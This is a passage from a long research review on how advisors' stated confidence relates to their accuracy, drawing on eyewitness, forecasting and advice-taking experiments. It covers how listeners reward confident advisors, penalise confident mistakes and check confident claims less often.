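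Garrett examined the first 250 DNA exonerations in the United States and obtained trial records for 161 cases with a mistaken eyewitness. In 34 of these (21%), witnesses testified that they had been unsure at first. The total rises to 91 cases (57%) when it includes witnesses who had initially picked a filler, another suspect or nobody, and some who had said they never saw the attacker's face. Police had recorded the whole identification procedure in only four cases. For the rest, the evidence comes from what witnesses remembered at trial, and feedback distorts this kind of memory.

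The critics are right that these records can't show that confident first identifications are rarely wrong. Even complete records of exonerations couldn't, because they would show only how many of the mistaken witnesses had been confident. To estimate how often confident witnesses are wrong, researchers would also need to count the confident witnesses who were right, and Berkowitz and colleagues point out that no database does so. The experiments do give that error rate, because the researchers know who the culprit is, but it is unclear how well their conditions match those of real cases.

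One difference is that a witness's memory may be contaminated before the lineup. Berkowitz and colleagues imagine a shop clerk who sees a suspect's photograph in a newspaper, decides this is the man who punched him, and then confidently picks the same man from a police lineup. The police could follow every recommended step and still record misplaced confidence. The problem may be common. In 321 of 703 exonerations involving mistaken witnesses, the person first became a suspect because of an eyewitness's memory.

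Confidence also predicts accuracy better for some witnesses than for others. Berkowitz and colleagues cite research in which people who were poor at recognising faces were right only about 60% of the time when they claimed 100% confidence. Other studies they cite found that children under 11 were overconfident in their mistaken identifications, and that confidence was less informative for witnesses aged 40 or over. Averages across all witnesses hide these differences, and jurors rarely know which group a witness belongs to.

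Researchers also disagree about lineups that meet only some of the recommended conditions. Loftus and Greenspan asked how to interpret them, according to *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of several commentaries on the review. Mickes, Clark and Gronlund (2017) warned against taking Wixted and Wells to mean that confidence is informative only under pristine conditions, since it can remain useful when some of those conditions aren't met. The experiments with unfair lineups support both sides. In several of them, confident witnesses were still right more often than hesitant ones, but much less often than a jury might assume.

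### Calibration in a forecasting tournament

Forecasting is closer to what most advisors do than picking a face from a lineup. Moore and colleagues analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions over three years. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran the forecasting tournament and wrote the questions. One was whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by the end of September 2011. The agency left out questions about events that seemed less than 10% or more than 90% likely, which it considered too easy.

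Forecasters gave a probability for every possible outcome and could revise their forecasts until the question closed. Moore and colleagues used each forecaster's highest probability as the measure of confidence. They paid participants a modest sum for taking part and ranked them publicly by their Brier scores. They randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and to receive an hour of training or none. The training taught forecasters to ask how often similar events had happened before, to average several opinions, and to beware of both overconfidence and excessive caution.

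On average, forecasters were 65.4% confident and right 63.3% of the time, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. An earlier review of research on overconfidence had put the average gap at 9 points, and Tetlock's study of political experts had found 12. Individual forecasters varied their confidence from question to question and were right more often when they were more confident, so the small average gap did not come from everyone giving similar answers.

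| Condition | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training reduced overconfidence mainly by lowering confidence, while working in teams did so mainly by raising accuracy. Among people working alone, training roughly halved overconfidence, and the benefit lasted through the forecasting year. The evidence that teams reduce overconfidence is weaker, because the difference between untrained teams and untrained individuals could have been due to chance. Moore and colleagues suspect that their teams avoided the usual pressures of group discussion because members were strangers who met only online and whose only goal was accuracy.

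Confidence was least reliable at the top of the scale. Forecasters claimed complete certainty in 7.8% of forecasts, and only 84% of those came true, compared with 90% of forecasts made at 95% confidence. The extreme forecasts were especially poor when made soon after a question opened. Moore and colleagues liken them to swinging for a home run. The leaderboard may have encouraged such gambles, as models of forecasting contests would predict, but the study did not test forecasters' motives.

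Confidence and accuracy rose together as a question's closing date approached, with a small gap between them throughout. But people with two or three years of experience were no better calibrated than those with one, and even untrained people working alone did well from the start. The tournament therefore shows that good calibration is possible on hard political questions, but not which of its features were responsible. The participants were also unusual, since about a quarter had doctorates and many spent several hours a week on their forecasts.

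### When confidence carries information

An advisor's confidence is most useful when it concerns a particular claim, and it is more useful to a listener who knows how that advisor's confidence varies. A claim to general expertise is a poor substitute. The tournament's forecasters rated their expertise on each question, and these ratings had little relation to accuracy or calibration. Moore and colleagues suggest that people can tell when they know more about a question than they did before, but have to guess how their knowledge compares with other people's.

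A stranger's confidence can be informative if others have faced the same task and use the confidence scale similarly. Witnesses in an experiment have all watched the same crime and answered the same question, so much of the difference in their confidence reflects how well they remember the culprit. Two financial advisors may differ in training, habits of speech and the cases they have seen, so a client who hears "I'm sure" from one of them cannot tell how much of that confidence comes from the evidence.

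Approval from clients or colleagues can also raise an advisor's confidence without adding any knowledge. A listener does better to ask how sure the advisor was on first reaching a conclusion, and to look for a written record of it, than to rely on how sure the advisor sounds once others have agreed.

Confidence would track accuracy less closely than in these studies if people had an incentive to bluff. Wixted and Wells assume an honest witness, and Moore and colleagues note that their forecasters had less to gain from bold claims than experts who appear in the media or sell books.

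## Experiments on whether people favour confident advisors

### Two stock advisors with equal records

Price and Stone asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisors who had each estimated the probability that various stocks would rise. The moderate advisor was reasonably well calibrated, while the extreme advisor was overconfident. According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors*, the advisors assessed 24 stocks and predicted the same number correctly. Even so, two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the extreme advisor.

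Students tended to prefer the extreme advisor in all three of Price and Stone's experiments. They might simply have liked boldness, so the second and third experiments also measured how knowledgeable students thought each advisor was, and students rated the extreme advisor as more knowledgeable. The third experiment also measured how many "categorically correct" predictions students thought each advisor had made, meaning predictions on the right side of 50%. If a stock rises, predictions of a 60% and a 95% chance of a rise are both categorically correct. Students thought the extreme advisor had made more of these predictions, although both advisors had made the same number. Both beliefs were correlated with preferring the extreme advisor.

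The students' mistake about the totals makes it harder to tell which hypothesis about listeners the result supports. The two advisors resemble Anna and Ben, who were each right seven times in ten, and most students chose the equivalent of Anna, as the confidence heuristic predicts. But the calibration hypothesis predicts a preference for Ben only if listeners know that the records are equal. A student who thought the extreme advisor had been right more often would also have thought some of the extra confidence was justified. The experiments are therefore better evidence that confidence distorts people's impression of an advisor's record than that people ignore a record they have understood.

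The third experiment also suggested that the preference was stronger among students with more authoritarian right-wing attitudes and among those with a high need for cognition, meaning that they enjoy thinking hard. The second link is odd if the confidence heuristic is a nearly effortless shortcut, since such people should rely on it less.

### Why real advisors are harder to study

Whereas Price and Stone chose their advisors' numbers, Sniezek and Van Swol studied real pairs, in which one person made a decision and the other gave advice. In one experiment they examined five things that might lead decision-makers to adopt an advisor's answer: their trust in the advisor, the advisor's confidence, the advisor's accuracy, whether the two already knew each other, and whether the decision-maker could set the advisor's pay. Trust and confidence were both associated with adopting the answer, but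 only confidence remained in a stepwise regression, which adds predictors one at a time and keeps only those that improve the prediction.

People who follow confident real advisors may not be responding to the confidence itself, because more confident advisors also tend to be more accurate and more expert. *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)* (Van Zant, 2021) cites Sniezek and Van Swol, among others, as finding this. Confident advisors may also give better reasons, and the decision-maker may be responding to those reasons. When a question is easy, the advisor is sure of the answer, but the decision-maker may know it too and agree without using the advice.

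Including accuracy in the regression only partly deals with this, because whether an answer was right is a poor guide to how well the advisor argued for it. The result also does not show that trust is unimportant. If confidence works by making people trust the advisor, the measures of confidence and trust overlap, and the regression may drop one of them.

Using invented advisors avoids these problems but also removes the link between confidence and skill that can make confidence a useful cue. The students were wrong to prefer the extreme advisor in this experiment, because both advisors had equal records. Outside the laboratory, the same preference would sometimes lead them to the better advisor.

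### "Not sure" and "more likely"

An advisor can be confident and still give uncertain advice, such as a range or a probability. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) tested confidence and uncertainty separately. Across 11 studies, 4,806 participants received advice and then forecast an uncertain event. In nine studies they rated the quality of the advice, and in the other two they chose between two advisors.

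As in earlier research, participants judged confident advisors more favourably than advisors who said they were "not sure". But they did not judge advisors less favourably for giving a range of outcomes, stating a numerical probability, or saying that one event was "more likely" than another. When they had to choose between an advisor who gave certain advice and one who gave uncertain advice, they more often chose the latter.

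In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...* (2023), Gaertig and Simmons measured what 17,615 participants did with advice in 12 studies, because people can approve of advice without following it. Ten of the studies were about upcoming American basketball, baseball or football games. Participants made their own forecasts, saw a forecast from a statistical model or a human advisor, and in most studies chose which of the two to submit for a cash bonus. Some saw only a best guess, for example that two football teams would score 45 points in total. Others also learned that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60.

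In 11 of the 12 studies, participants followed the advice more when it came with an interval, and in seven of these the difference was statistically significant. The effect was small. In the largest study, with 3,842 participants, people chose the model's forecast 33.1% of the time when it came with an interval and 30.4% when it did not. In most of the studies the model's forecasts were more accurate than the participants' own, so people usually kept the worse forecast with or without an interval.

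The effect also appeared outside sport. In July 2020, participants predicted how many confirmed COVID-19 deaths the United States would have by 1 August and could revise their answers after seeing a published model's prediction. The average weight of advice was 0.52 when the prediction included a 95% interval and 0.48 when it did not. In the last study, participants guessed how many of 100 earlier survey respondents had a given preference, such as preferring politics to sports. They chose a human advisor's guess over their own 34.8% of the time when it came without an interval, 40.6% with a 75% interval, and 40.8% with a 95% interval.

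### Why an interval can persuade

In the survey study, participants rated the same guesses as slightly more accurate when the advisor included an interval. The average rating on a nine-point scale was 5.37 without an interval, 5.67 with a 75% interval and 5.77 with a 95% interval. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that people know the events being predicted are uncertain and find an advisor who acknowledges this more credible.

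People can also use an interval to judge their own forecasts. A participant who predicted 70 points in the football example would learn that such a high total was unlikely according to the model. In one baseball study, participants whose own forecasts fell outside the interval chose the advisor's forecast 58.8% of the time when they could see the interval and 45.8% when they could not. Among those whose forecasts fell inside it, the figures were 28.0% and 26.2%. In the COVID-19 study, seeing the interval made people with forecasts inside it give the advice less weight, an average of 0.37 instead of 0.43. They may have taken the interval as a sign that their own forecasts were reasonable. Gaertig and Simmons did not plan this analysis, but participants made their first forecasts before seeing any advice, so the comparisons are still between randomly assigned groups.

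In the baseball study just described, adding an interval raised the share of participants who followed the advice from 31.1% to 35.4%, even though the advisor's forecasts were random numbers and participants would have done better to keep their own. In another study, Gaertig and Simmons randomly assigned people to good or random advice and found no sign that the interval's effect depended on the quality of the advice. Showing participants how the advisor had done in earlier games did not detectably change the effect either.

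### A confident manner and a claim of certainty

Gaertig and Simmons conclude from their 2018 studies that advisors benefit from speaking confidently but not from claiming false certainty. Advisors can express confidence in their own judgment without claiming to be certain about the event. A weather forecaster who says "there is a 70% chance of rain" can be completely confident in that estimate while admitting that it may stay dry. One who says "I'm not sure, but I think it will rain" casts doubt on their own judgment and doesn't tell the listener how likely rain is.

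| Comparison | Studies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More extreme or more moderate probabilities | Price and Stone | About two thirds would hire the more extreme advisor |
| Confident or "not sure" | Gaertig and Simmons, 2018 | Confident advisor judged more favourably |
| Certain advice or uncertain advice | Gaertig and Simmons, 2018 | Uncertain advice not marked down, and chosen more often in a direct choice |
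| Best guess alone or with an interval | Gaertig and Simmons, 2023 | Advice with an interval followed slightly more in 11 of 12 studies |

The distinction explains why people can dislike "I'm not sure" and still accept "70% likely", but it doesn't explain Price and Stone's result. Both of their advisors gave numerical probabilities, a form of uncertainty that Gaertig and Simmons found people accept. If only the way advisors expressed uncertainty mattered, the students should have had no preference, but most chose the advisor with the more extreme numbers.

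The results may fit together if people respond differently to whether an advisor admits uncertainty and to how much uncertainty the advisor admits. Advisors seem to lose little or no favour by giving a probability instead of a flat prediction. When two advisors both give probabilities, the one whose number is closer to 0% or 100% seems to know more, and would be more useful if the numbers were justified. Sah and colleagues' participants also found confident advisors more credible when the participants had no feedback on accuracy, and those advisors also differed in the percentages they stated. No experiment described here varied the advisor's manner, the form of the advice and the size of the probability independently, so this explanation is a conjecture.

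The 2023 studies are also weaker evidence than they may seem against the idea that people favour certainty. A best guess without an interval doesn't claim certainty, so participants were comparing advice that left the uncertainty unstated with advice that quantified it. An interval can make an advisor sound more confident, since "a 95% chance" is a strong claim about where the answer lies. An advisor who said "it will be exactly 45 points" might have done worse than advisors who gave either kind of advice.

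### What advisors do when they want to be hired

Advisors may exaggerate their confidence because they expect listeners to reward it. To test this, Van Zant compared people giving advice with people making the same judgments in private. In the first of five studies, 216 online workers saw a year of prices for each of ten stocks, predicted whether the next month's price would be above or below a given level, and stated their confidence from 50% to 100%. Some did this in private. The others were advisors, each with a partner who saw the advisor's confidence and then decided whether to pay for the prediction. Each time the partner paid, the advisor earned a ticket in a $50 raffle.

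The partner was an algorithm based on the choices of 101 earlier participants. In the first round, it was more likely to hire confident advisors. After that, confidence did not improve any advisor's chance of being hired, and among advisors who had just been wrong, the more confident ones were less likely to be hired. Advisors would therefore have done better to state less confidence, but they remained more overconfident than the private group through the last round. The private group became less overconfident after a wrong prediction, while advisors did not, although this difference could have been due to chance.

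Wanting to be hired accounted for only a small part of the overconfidence. Average confidence across the advisors and the private group was 81%, but only 53% of predictions were right. The reported averages imply that advisors stated about three percentage points more confidence than the private group, so most of the 28-point gap was present even when people had no audience.

Van Zant's second study tested whether advisors believed their own exaggerations. Each participant gave a partner advice about stocks, then judged the same stocks again in private, with a raffle that rewarded honest probabilities under a version of the Brier score. Half stated the chance that they could "accurately tell" the partner which way the price would go, and the other half stated the chance that the price would end up above or below a given level. Both questions call for the same number, but only the first draws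 attention to the advisor's competence. Advisors who answered that question stated more confidence to their partner than in private, while those who answered the question about the price showed no clear difference.

Gaertig and Simmons found the same pattern in listeners, who marked advisors down for doubting their own judgment but not for saying the event was uncertain. Van Zant suggests asking an advisor "How likely is this to happen?" rather than "How confident are you in your prediction?"

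In a third study, Van Zant removed the reward for being hired, and advisors no longer stated more confidence than they did in private. If anything, they stated slightly less. This suggests that advisors had exaggerated for their own benefit, rather than to be helpful by giving a bolder forecast, which can seem more informative.

In a fourth study, participants guessed people's weights from photographs and gave ranges that were supposed to contain the true weight 90% of the time but did so only 61% of the time. When participants could earn a bonus for seeming expert, the ranges they showed others were slightly narrower than their private ones. The narrower ranges may not have gained them much influence, since Gaertig and Simmons's participants followed advice with a 75% interval no more than advice with a wider 95% interval. However, Gaertig and Simmons cite Radzevick and Moore's finding that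 people more often choose advisors who give more precise estimates.

Van Zant also surveyed professional advisors in fields such as law, finance and consulting. Each of the 94 people in the analysis described one occasion when convincing someone of their expertise mattered for their job or pay, and one when it did not. When it mattered, 37% said they had conveyed more confidence than they knew was justified, compared with 16% when it did not. Van Zant rewarded truthful answers with larger donations to charity, but people may still have been reluctant to admit exaggerating, or may have misremembered the occasions.

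Van Zant does not recommend ignoring confidence, because it still tends to rise with accuracy and expertise. A client can instead look for an advisor whose pay doesn't depend on winning clients.

### How listeners use their own confidence to judge an advisor

Listeners who never learn whether an advisor was right can still notice whether the advisor agrees with them. Pescetelli and Yeung, in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018), propose that people also consider how sure they were of their own answers. If a listener is certain of an answer, an advisor who disagrees is probably wrong, but if the listener was only guessing, disagreement is little evidence either way.

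The logic works as long as the listener is right more often than chance and the two make their mistakes independently. On a question with two possible answers, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. If the listener is right with probability *a* and the advisor with probability *b*, then

probability of agreement = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

Suppose a listener is right 70% of the time. An advisor who is right 80% of the time will agree with her on 62% of questions, and one who is right 60% of the time will agree on 54%, so a 20-point difference in accuracy produces only an 8-point difference in agreement. On questions where she is confident and right 90% of the time, they agree with her 74% and 58% of the time, a difference of 16 points. When she is guessing, each agrees with her half the time, so she can't tell them apart. She therefore learns more about their accuracy by giving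 most weight to agreement on the questions she is sure about.

A listener can use the same method to judge an advisor's calibration. Suppose an advisor is right 90% of the time after saying "I'm sure" and 60% of the time after saying "I think". This listener will find that the advisor agrees with her on 66% of the "I'm sure" answers and 54% of the "I think" answers. If the advisor's confidence were unrelated to accuracy, the two rates would be the same.

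Pescetelli and Yeung tested the idea with a task in which participants could judge the answer for themselves. Two boxes of dots appeared for 160 milliseconds, and participants said which contained more dots and how sure they were. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that each person would be right about 71% of the time. Participants then heard one of four virtual advisors, who differed in accuracy and calibration, say something like "I'm sure it was on the left" or "I think it was on the left". They could then revise their answer and confidence. Half of the 46 participants learned the right answer after each trial, and the other half got no feedback.

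Participants could distinguish the advisors, even by calibration, with or without feedback. They could do so because the advisors' mistakes were independent of their own. In two further experiments, Pescetelli and Yeung made the mistakes overlap, and participants without feedback misjudged the advisors in predictable ways. In the extreme case, an advisor who makes all the same mistakes as a listener will always agree with her and seem infallible, but will be right only as often as she is. Her own confidence will not help her notice this if she is sure of the mistakes they share. Pescetelli and Yeung expect such overlap to be common online, where people can easily choose to hear from those who share their information and biases.

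The method also fails when the listener knows nothing about the question. At *a* = 0.5, every advisor agrees with the listener half the time, however accurate the advice is. For example, a patient who has no idea which of two diagnoses is right may have little to judge the doctors by except how sure each one sounds.

### How far the experiments generalise

Most of these advisors were fictional, and participants judged them from a few numbers, a sentence or a recorded voice within a single short study. Participants could not question the advisor, ask for a second opinion or hear from earlier clients. Price and Stone's participants were all college students, and Gaertig and Simmons (2023) recruited theirs online in the United States. Attitudes to uncertainty may differ in other countries.

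The subject of the advice probably matters too. People don't expect to know the exact score of a football game in advance, so a precise forecast without a margin of error may seem naive. Gaertig and Simmons note that people may tolerate uncertainty less in medicine and prefer a doctor who adds a clear recommendation. The advice in their 2023 studies expressed uncertainty only in numbers, so the studies don't show how people respond to an AI system that hedges in words.

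Several research groups have found that people prefer confident advisors to "not sure" ones. The evidence that adding an interval helps comes mainly from one pair of researchers, who preregistered all 12 of their 2023 studies. The evidence that advisors deliberately exaggerate is less settled. Van Zant reports that earlier attempts to show this had failed and that most of them were never published.

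## Experiments in which confident advisors turn out to be wrong

### Two witnesses who make the same mistake

A preference for confident advisors would do less harm if listeners turned against those advisors after a confident mistake. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, Tenney and her colleagues asked college students to judge two witnesses to a car accident, one confident and one unsure. The students at first found the confident witness more credible, but after learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, they found the unsure one more credible. The British Psychological Society reports the researchers' warning that, without appropriate confidence, one mistake will cast doubt on everything else a witness says.

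Both witnesses made the same mistake, and it did not concern the accident itself. The calibration hypothesis therefore predicts the reversal, which neither the confidence heuristic nor a concern for accuracy alone would produce.

Listeners have good reason to react this way, because a confident mistake is stronger evidence of poor judgment than a hesitant one. Suppose half of all witnesses are careful and half are careless. When they say they are sure, careful witnesses are right 95% of the time and careless ones 60%. When they say they are unsure, the figures are 60% and 50%. Careless witnesses who say they are sure are wrong eight times as often as careful ones who say so, so one confident mistake lowers the probability that a witness is careful from 50% to 11%. A hesitant mistake lowers it only to 44%. A correct confident claim raises it from 50% to 61%, and a witness would need five correct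 confident claims to make up for one confident mistake.

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues followed up in 2008 with two experiments in which participants chose between opposing witnesses. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone could explain whom they found credible. In the second experiment, participants also learned that the witnesses had a good excuse for their mistake. Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, repeated that experiment online with 108 people and added a new one with 109.

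In their version, two witnesses disagreed about which car had caused an accident, but both identified the same man as a passenger in one of the cars. One witness was confident about everything, while the other was confident about the accident and the weather but unsure about the passenger. Participants rated each witness's credibility from 1 to 6 and said whose testimony they believed. They did this after reading the testimony, again after learning whether the witnesses had identified the right passenger, and again after learning how good the witnesses' evidence had been.

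| What participants had just learned | Confident witness's credibility | Unsure witness's credibility | Share believing the confident witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment:** testimony only | 4.38 | 3.79 | 63% |
| Both identified the wrong man | 2.67 | 4.10 | 22% |
| The man had an identical twin | 4.07 | 3.94 | 63% |
| **Second experiment:** testimony only | 4.42 | 4.03 | 65% |
| Both identified the right man | 4.79 | 4.10 | 74% |
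| Neither could have seen his face | 3.43 | 3.94 | 49% |

In the first experiment, the mistake lowered the confident witness's rating by 1.71 points but didn't lower the unsure witness's, which rose slightly, perhaps because participants learned at the same time that both witnesses had been right about the weather. In the second experiment, the unsure witness's rating hardly changed when he proved right, so participants didn't penalize him for being too cautious.

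### Good reasons and lucky guesses

After the mistake, participants in the first experiment learned that the passenger had an identical twin who was also a friend of the driver. Both witnesses therefore had a good reason for naming the wrong man, and the confident one regained most of his credibility. In the 2008 experiment, he had regained all of it and was again rated more credible than the unsure witness. In the repeat, his rating stayed slightly below where it started and no longer differed clearly from the unsure witness's, although most participants went back to believing him.

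In the second experiment, both witnesses had identified the right man, but camera footage then showed that he had kept his back turned and that neither could have seen his face. The confident witness's rating fell from 4.79 to 3.43, below the unsure witness's. Pozzi and Mazzarella conclude that listeners care less about whether a confident claim proved true than about whether the speaker had enough evidence to be confident. They cite similar experiments by Kneer (2018) on plain assertions, in which people thought it acceptable to assert something false on good evidence but not something true on poor evidence.

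The camera footage showed that nobody standing where the witnesses stood could have answered the question, which exposed the confident witness's bluff even though his answer was right. The solvability check in Backus and Little's model of experts who won't admit ignorance does the same thing. But about half of the participants still believed his account of the accident, so this kind of exposure removed his advantage without destroying his credibility.

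An excuse can also protect a bluffer. Here the experimenters supplied the excuse about an identical twin, and participants had no reason to doubt it. Outside the experiment, advisors usually supply their own excuses for confident mistakes, and clients may be no better at judging the excuse than the original advice. An economist can blame a failed forecast on an unforeseeable shock, whether or not the analysis was sound. If clients accept such excuses too easily, the penalty for a confident mistake shrinks, and advisors can benefit from bluffing even when clients check every claim.

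### How much attention calibration takes

To judge an advisor's calibration, a listener has to remember how sure the advisor was about each claim, find out which claims were right, and compare the two. Judging confidence or accuracy alone is easier. Tenney and colleagues ran four experiments with adults and with children aged five and six, reported in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* (2011). Both groups preferred confident sources to unsure ones and accurate sources to inaccurate ones, but only the adults discredited a source whose confidence had been a poor guide to accuracy.

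The researchers then had adults do a second task while evaluating the sources. The distraction made the adults worse at using calibration, which suggests that children may fail to use it because it demands too much of them, rather than because they don't care about it. Adults outside the laboratory are often distracted too. A client listening to a financial advisor is also trying to follow the advice, and may not learn the outcome until months later, after forgetting how sure the advisor sounded.

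If listeners punish confident mistakes simply because they dislike arrogance, a modest manner should be enough to win them over. *The Social Consequences of Self Knowledge* (Tenney, 2011) reports five further experiments, two of them in interview settings. In the second interview experiment, observers valued people who knew their own strengths and weaknesses, not just modest people. Sah and colleagues note a weakness in the related experiments that Tenney and Spellman published the same year. The "modest" people in those experiments were unsure when right but also confident when wrong, so observers may have marked them down for the confident mistakes rather than for excessive modesty.

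### Five wrong answers in a row

The witness experiments gave participants a short story, with nothing at stake. In the first of Sah and colleagues' weight-guessing studies, 184 people, most of them students, could improve their chance of winning $100 by making better estimates. Each participant had one advisor, who was either confident (95% sure on average) or unsure (30% sure). For the first five photographs, the advisor was either right every time or off by 20 to 40 pounds every time, and participants learned the true weight after each one. For the next five, the advice was always right but came without a confidence level, and participants got no feedback. They rated the advisor at the end.

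Confidence raised the credibility of advisors who had been right and, as with the witnesses, lowered the credibility of those who had been wrong. Accurate advisors received an average credibility rating of 4.00 if confident and 3.67 if unsure. Inaccurate advisors received 2.23 if confident and 2.84 if unsure. The gap between accurate and inaccurate advisors was therefore 1.77 points when they were confident and 0.83 when they were unsure.

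The same participants did not act on these opinions when they revised their estimates. Over the last five photographs, when advisors no longer stated their confidence, the average weight of advice was 0.84 for advisors who had been accurate and 0.54 for those who had not, and the advisor's earlier confidence made no reliable difference. Sah and colleagues found the same result for the first five photographs, when every piece of advice came with a confidence level, so the reason is probably not that participants had forgotten how confident the advisor was. The correlation between credibility ratings and weight of advice was 0.44, so people's stated trust in an advisor only moderately predicted how far they followed the advice.

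Sah and colleagues offer several explanations for the mismatch. The measure of influence may have been less reliable than the average of six ratings, or people may not notice everything that sways them. Trust and influence may also have partly different causes; for example, someone can resent an advisor who was certain but wrong, yet still think the advisor's next estimate is the best information available.

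This last explanation may help account for how much influence bad advisors kept. Participants who had watched an advisor miss five times in a row still moved, on average, more than halfway towards the next piece of advice. They had some reason to, because they knew the advisor had seen a better picture. But people also seem to expect too much of advisors in general. In the three studies of *Unrealistic optimism in advice taking*, participants watched advisors predict a stock's performance. Some advisors did reliably better than chance, some no better and some worse. Despite repeated feedback, participants overestimated the advisors' accuracy and bet on their predictions more than the records justified. A model in which people start with optimistic expectations of advisors closely matched their decisions.

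The overconfidence in the photograph study was also unusually easy to spot. A calibrated advisor who was 95% sure each time would have about a three in ten million chance of being wrong five times in a row. Anna, the forecaster who says 90% and is right seven times in ten, is much harder to catch. A calibrated advisor who says 90% would do that badly or worse in about 7% of runs of ten forecasts, so a client who had seen all ten couldn't rule out bad luck. Sah and colleagues point to this difference in discussing why Price and Stone's students preferred an overconfident advisor. The two stock advisors' probabilities were only 15 percentage points apart, and both advisors were right about 18 of 24 stocks. Listeners may penalize overconfidence when it is extreme but not notice it when it is milder.

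### When feedback is missing or costs money

Few clients learn how good each piece of advice was right after using it. In Sah and colleagues' second study, 377 people each judged five photographs, and feedback on the advisor was free, unavailable or for sale.

| Feedback on the advisor | Credibility, confident and unsure advisor | Weight of advice, confident and unsure advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 3.40 and 3.62 (no reliable difference) | 0.72 and 0.63 (no reliable difference) |
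| None | 3.54 and 3.20 | 0.93 and 0.60 |
| For sale | no reliable difference | 0.77 and 0.54 |

When feedback was free, advisors who were always wrong again received lower average ratings if they had been confident (2.39) than if they had been unsure (2.98). This time, accurate advisors' ratings were not detectably lower if they had been unsure (the two averages were 4.27 and 4.41). An advisor who may be wrong therefore risks little by admitting doubt if clients will soon find out who was right.

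Without feedback, participants moved 93% of the way towards a confident advisor's estimate and 60% of the way towards an unsure one's. The quality of the advice made no difference because they couldn't see it. Participants with no feedback rated a confident, accurate advisor 3.54 on average, while those who saw that the advice was right gave a rating of 4.41. Yet the two groups gave that advisor's estimates almost equal weight, averaging 0.89 without feedback and 0.84 with it. Participants who had no proof that the advice was right seem to have been more cautious in rating the advisor, but not in relying on the advice. Sah and colleagues suggest that they may have had little choice, since they had no other source of information.

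When feedback was for sale, participants bought it about 22% of the time, and 44% bought it at least once. They were less likely to check a confident advisor. Only 35% of participants with a confident advisor bought any feedback, compared with 53% of those with an unsure advisor. Participants with a confident advisor bought feedback on an average of 0.63 of the five photographs, compared with 1.58 for those with an unsure advisor.

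Participants could have bought few checks without being careless. Each check cost one lottery ticket, half the most they could earn from a photograph. The result arrived only after their final estimate, so it could help only with later photographs, and a check on the last photograph couldn't help anyone win. But a check cost the same for every advisor, so the price can't explain why participants checked confident advisors less often.

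An undetected mistake does more damage when it comes from a confident advisor, because people follow that advice further. Yet a listener who presumes that advisors are well calibrated might see little to learn from checking one who is 95% sure. Among participants who bought no feedback, the average weight of advice was 0.83 for a confident advisor and 0.42 for an unsure one. Among those who bought it, the averages were 0.67 and 0.68. Participants chose whether to buy feedback, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and the feedback may not be the only reason the buyers gave confident and unsure advisors about the same weight.

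In the earlier example of an advisor who gains by bluffing, listeners check the same share of claims however sure the advisor sounds. But these participants checked about 13% of a confident advisor's estimates and 32% of an unsure one's. If real clients behave similarly, confidence attracts trust and reduces the chance that anyone will discover it was unjustified. A bluffer then faces a smaller expected penalty than the average rate of checking would suggest.

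### What buyers reward in a market for advice

Sah and colleagues gave each participant a single fictional advisor. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) had volunteers sell advice to other volunteers, who earned cash for correctly guessing people's weights from photographs. Advisors stated the probability that the weight fell in various ranges. Ariely gives the example of an advisor who put a 70% chance on 170 to 179 pounds and 15% on another range. In each of eight rounds, a buyer chose one of four advisors after seeing how confident each was, but not which weights they had named.

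The blog post *Being An Expert Doesn’t Make You Look Like An Expert. This Does* quotes a *New Scientist* article that described the results. More confident advisors found more buyers from the first round, and advisors responded by giving more and more precise answers. In later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisors who had been wrong before. But their preference for confidence outweighed this, and an advisor could recover from a mistake by sounding surer the next time.

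Radzevick and Moore then removed the competition by pairing each buyer with one advisor, whose advice the buyer could buy or decline. Advisors were still overconfident, and overconfidence still helped them sell, but their answers no longer grew more precise from round to round. In a third study, competition again increased overconfidence, even though advisors differed in quality, which might have led buyers to reward the better ones for their accuracy.

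Advisors need more confidence when they compete for a buyer. A lone advisor only has to seem better informed than the buyer, but an advisor with three rivals has to seem better informed than all of them, and earns nothing if the buyer picks someone else. Forecasting contests that give a prize only to the winner create a similar incentive.

Buyers who pick the most confident advisor would also get overconfident advice even if nobody exaggerated on purpose. Suppose four advisors are each right 60% of the time but, through honest misjudgment, say they are 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% sure. Their average overconfidence is only 5 percentage points, but the most confident advisor is overconfident by 20 points and no more accurate than the others.

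Unlike these buyers, the students turned against the confident witness, although both groups knew about past mistakes. This is perhaps partly because the students judged two people who had made the same mistake, so the difference in confidence was easy to see. Buyers had to remember up to seven earlier rounds for several advisors, but they could see the confidence of each new offer. If a distracting task makes it harder to use calibration, a complicated record could do the same. The advisors were also real people, so the more confident ones may sometimes have known more. In that case it was reasonable for buyers to pay something extra for confidence, though they still paid too much.

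Radzevick and Moore blame customers for much of the problem. Van Zant quotes them as saying that customers who reward confidence without adequately penalising mistakes are "getting what they paid for". This implies that advisors would tone down their claims if customers became stricter. Van Zant points out that earlier studies of repeated advice had not tested this, because in all of them advisors still gained more from confidence than they lost from mistakes. His own advisors kept exaggerating when he made overconfidence unprofitable.

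Van Zant suggests that exaggeration may have become a habit for people who want to look competent. Clients' reactions are also hard to learn from, because an advisor who loses a client rarely knows whether the client objected to the overconfidence, the price or the advice itself. A penalty can therefore protect clients by steering them to better advisors without making existing advisors more honest about their doubts.

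### Confident mistakes that cost little

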